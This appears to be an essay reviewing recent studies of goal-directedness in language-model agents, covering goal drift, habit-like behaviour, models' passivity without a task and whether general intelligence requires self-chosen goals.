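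A long conversation can make a model perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues also took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, which suggests that length was not the main cause of their weaker performance on the whole task. They also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could have achieved.

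These results support treating ability and goal pursuit as separate properties. GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it had to plan and build them. However, a model that uses only part of its ability still pursues the goal to some extent, so the experiment did not find general intelligence without goal pursuit. It also measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement could serve that goal instead.

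### Does the model follow a goal or a habit?

An agent may also do badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this inside OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through simulated grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

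Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association resembles a habit because it persists when the key no longer helps the model reach its goal.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The second network correctly identified about 70 per cent of the squares and usually put the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves.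 Changing the model's activity in a single layer did not reliably change its moves, so we don't yet know whether the model uses this internal picture of the grid to choose them.

Changing the goal partway through a task is a more direct test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) had models manage investments for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit, then changed the goal to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting adopted it well.

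In another experiment, messages and news put pressure on models to give up the profit goal. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from the goal, but the newer ones kept to it for all 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some models seemed to recognise the right goal but pursue it poorly. These models' behaviour depended on the record of what had already happened as well as on the goal in the instructions.

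The record of an agent's earlier steps can be enough to keep it going. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took 400 points from the middle of tasks in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". It also masked explicit descriptions of the task in the history, but left the rest of the history and the available actions visible. Agents often kept acting. But an agent can keep acting without completing its task, just as a person who forgot why she went into the kitchen might start washing up but would be unlikely to finish her errand.

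### What do models do without a task?

If language models have goals of their own, we might expect to see those goals when nobody gives the models a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten models in simulated public-service offices, such as one planning a hospital's ward cover. The files contained problems that an employee might deal with, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Three prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want," and a fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

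| | Open-ended prompts | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Read the office's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced a document or chose a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In about four-fifths of the open-ended runs, the model wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. Much of that activity was rereading files. In 32.4 per cent of the runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction.

This is roughly what we would expect of systems with abilities but few goals of their own. But a model may also wait for instructions because its developers trained it to, and "You have no assigned task", another of the open-ended prompts, could sound like a request to leave things alone. The models also differed greatly. Under the open-ended prompts, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90 per cent of runs, though much of it was boilerplate.

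Many of the ten models were small or fairly old. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked models to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the problems in 87 per cent of its runs and wrote something that contradicted the records in 35 per cent. We can't assume that stronger models will be as passive as most of those in the main experiment.

Designers can also build an agent to set its own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that such an agent was very good at solving the tasks it chose. But it kept a goal between runs only if it wrote the goal down, and if it did not record that it had finished a task, it might choose the same one again in its next run.

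*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and 175 people chose goals in a game. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions to make and then tried to guess its recipe. The human players earned no extra money for learning recipes, but they gradually explored the potions, in different ways from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Repeated runs of the same model also varied little.

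Making the same potion repeatedly is a sensible way to succeed as often as possible, so it doesn't show that a model lacks goals. The people seem to have wanted something else as well, perhaps to find out how the other potions worked. But Molinaro and colleagues told the models to choose a potion, so even here the models were choosing goals because they were told to.

### Does general intelligence need autonomy?

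*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that general intelligence does not require goals. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that the paper also concludes that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of a single test. The lowest level includes ordinary conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading language models have reached the first two levels. They also think a system can be generally intelligent without many features of human thinking, even if it never starts anything on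 its own initiative.

One critic objected that we can't treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, because we know that engineers built the models to predict text. But that knowledge doesn't settle whether the models are intelligent. We know exactly how AIXI would choose its actions, and it is still the most intelligent possible agent on Legg and Hutter's measure.

A better objection is that every level of evidence consists of tasks that someone else defined. Chen and colleagues can reply that we test people in the same way. A student who wins a gold medal in a mathematics competition has shown great ability, even if her parents made her enter. The evidence therefore supports their view that general ability doesn't require self-chosen goals, but it doesn't show that a system could use that ability without pursuing any goal.

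*Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) argues that nature can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms have therefore evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to act in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from the series of such systems that evolved on the way to humans. By this standard, a model that only answers questions lacks the organisation of an agent, however good its answers are.

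Tomasello's account can explain why general intelligence in animals comes with goals of their own, while Chen and colleagues can still be right that a machine might have general intelligence without such goals. A squirrel has nobody to tell it what to do, so flexible thinking would be useless to it unless it also had goals, whereas a language model's users supply the goals.

Agents trained with more reinforcement learning fit Tomasello's description better. When a coding agent repairs a program, it runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and runs the tests again. At least until the task ends, it is pursuing a goal, choosing how to do so and monitoring the results. Menon and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR has since reported faster growth. To complete a long task reliably,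 an agent must keep to its goal or have something else keep it on task.

These agents are therefore poor examples of intelligence without goals. Models trained only on prediction are better examples, but the older ones were also less capable. Reinforcement learning on tasks may have contributed to GPT-5's large gain over GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, and it had already used some reinforcement learning on GPT-4, based on people's ratings of its answers.

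For a better comparison, researchers could take two copies of a model trained only on prediction, train one with reinforcement learning on tasks, give the other the same amount of additional prediction training, and test both on unfamiliar tasks. If only the copy with reinforcement learning became much more general, that would support the claim that training to reach goals helps to produce general intelligence, but it wouldn't make goals part of the definition.
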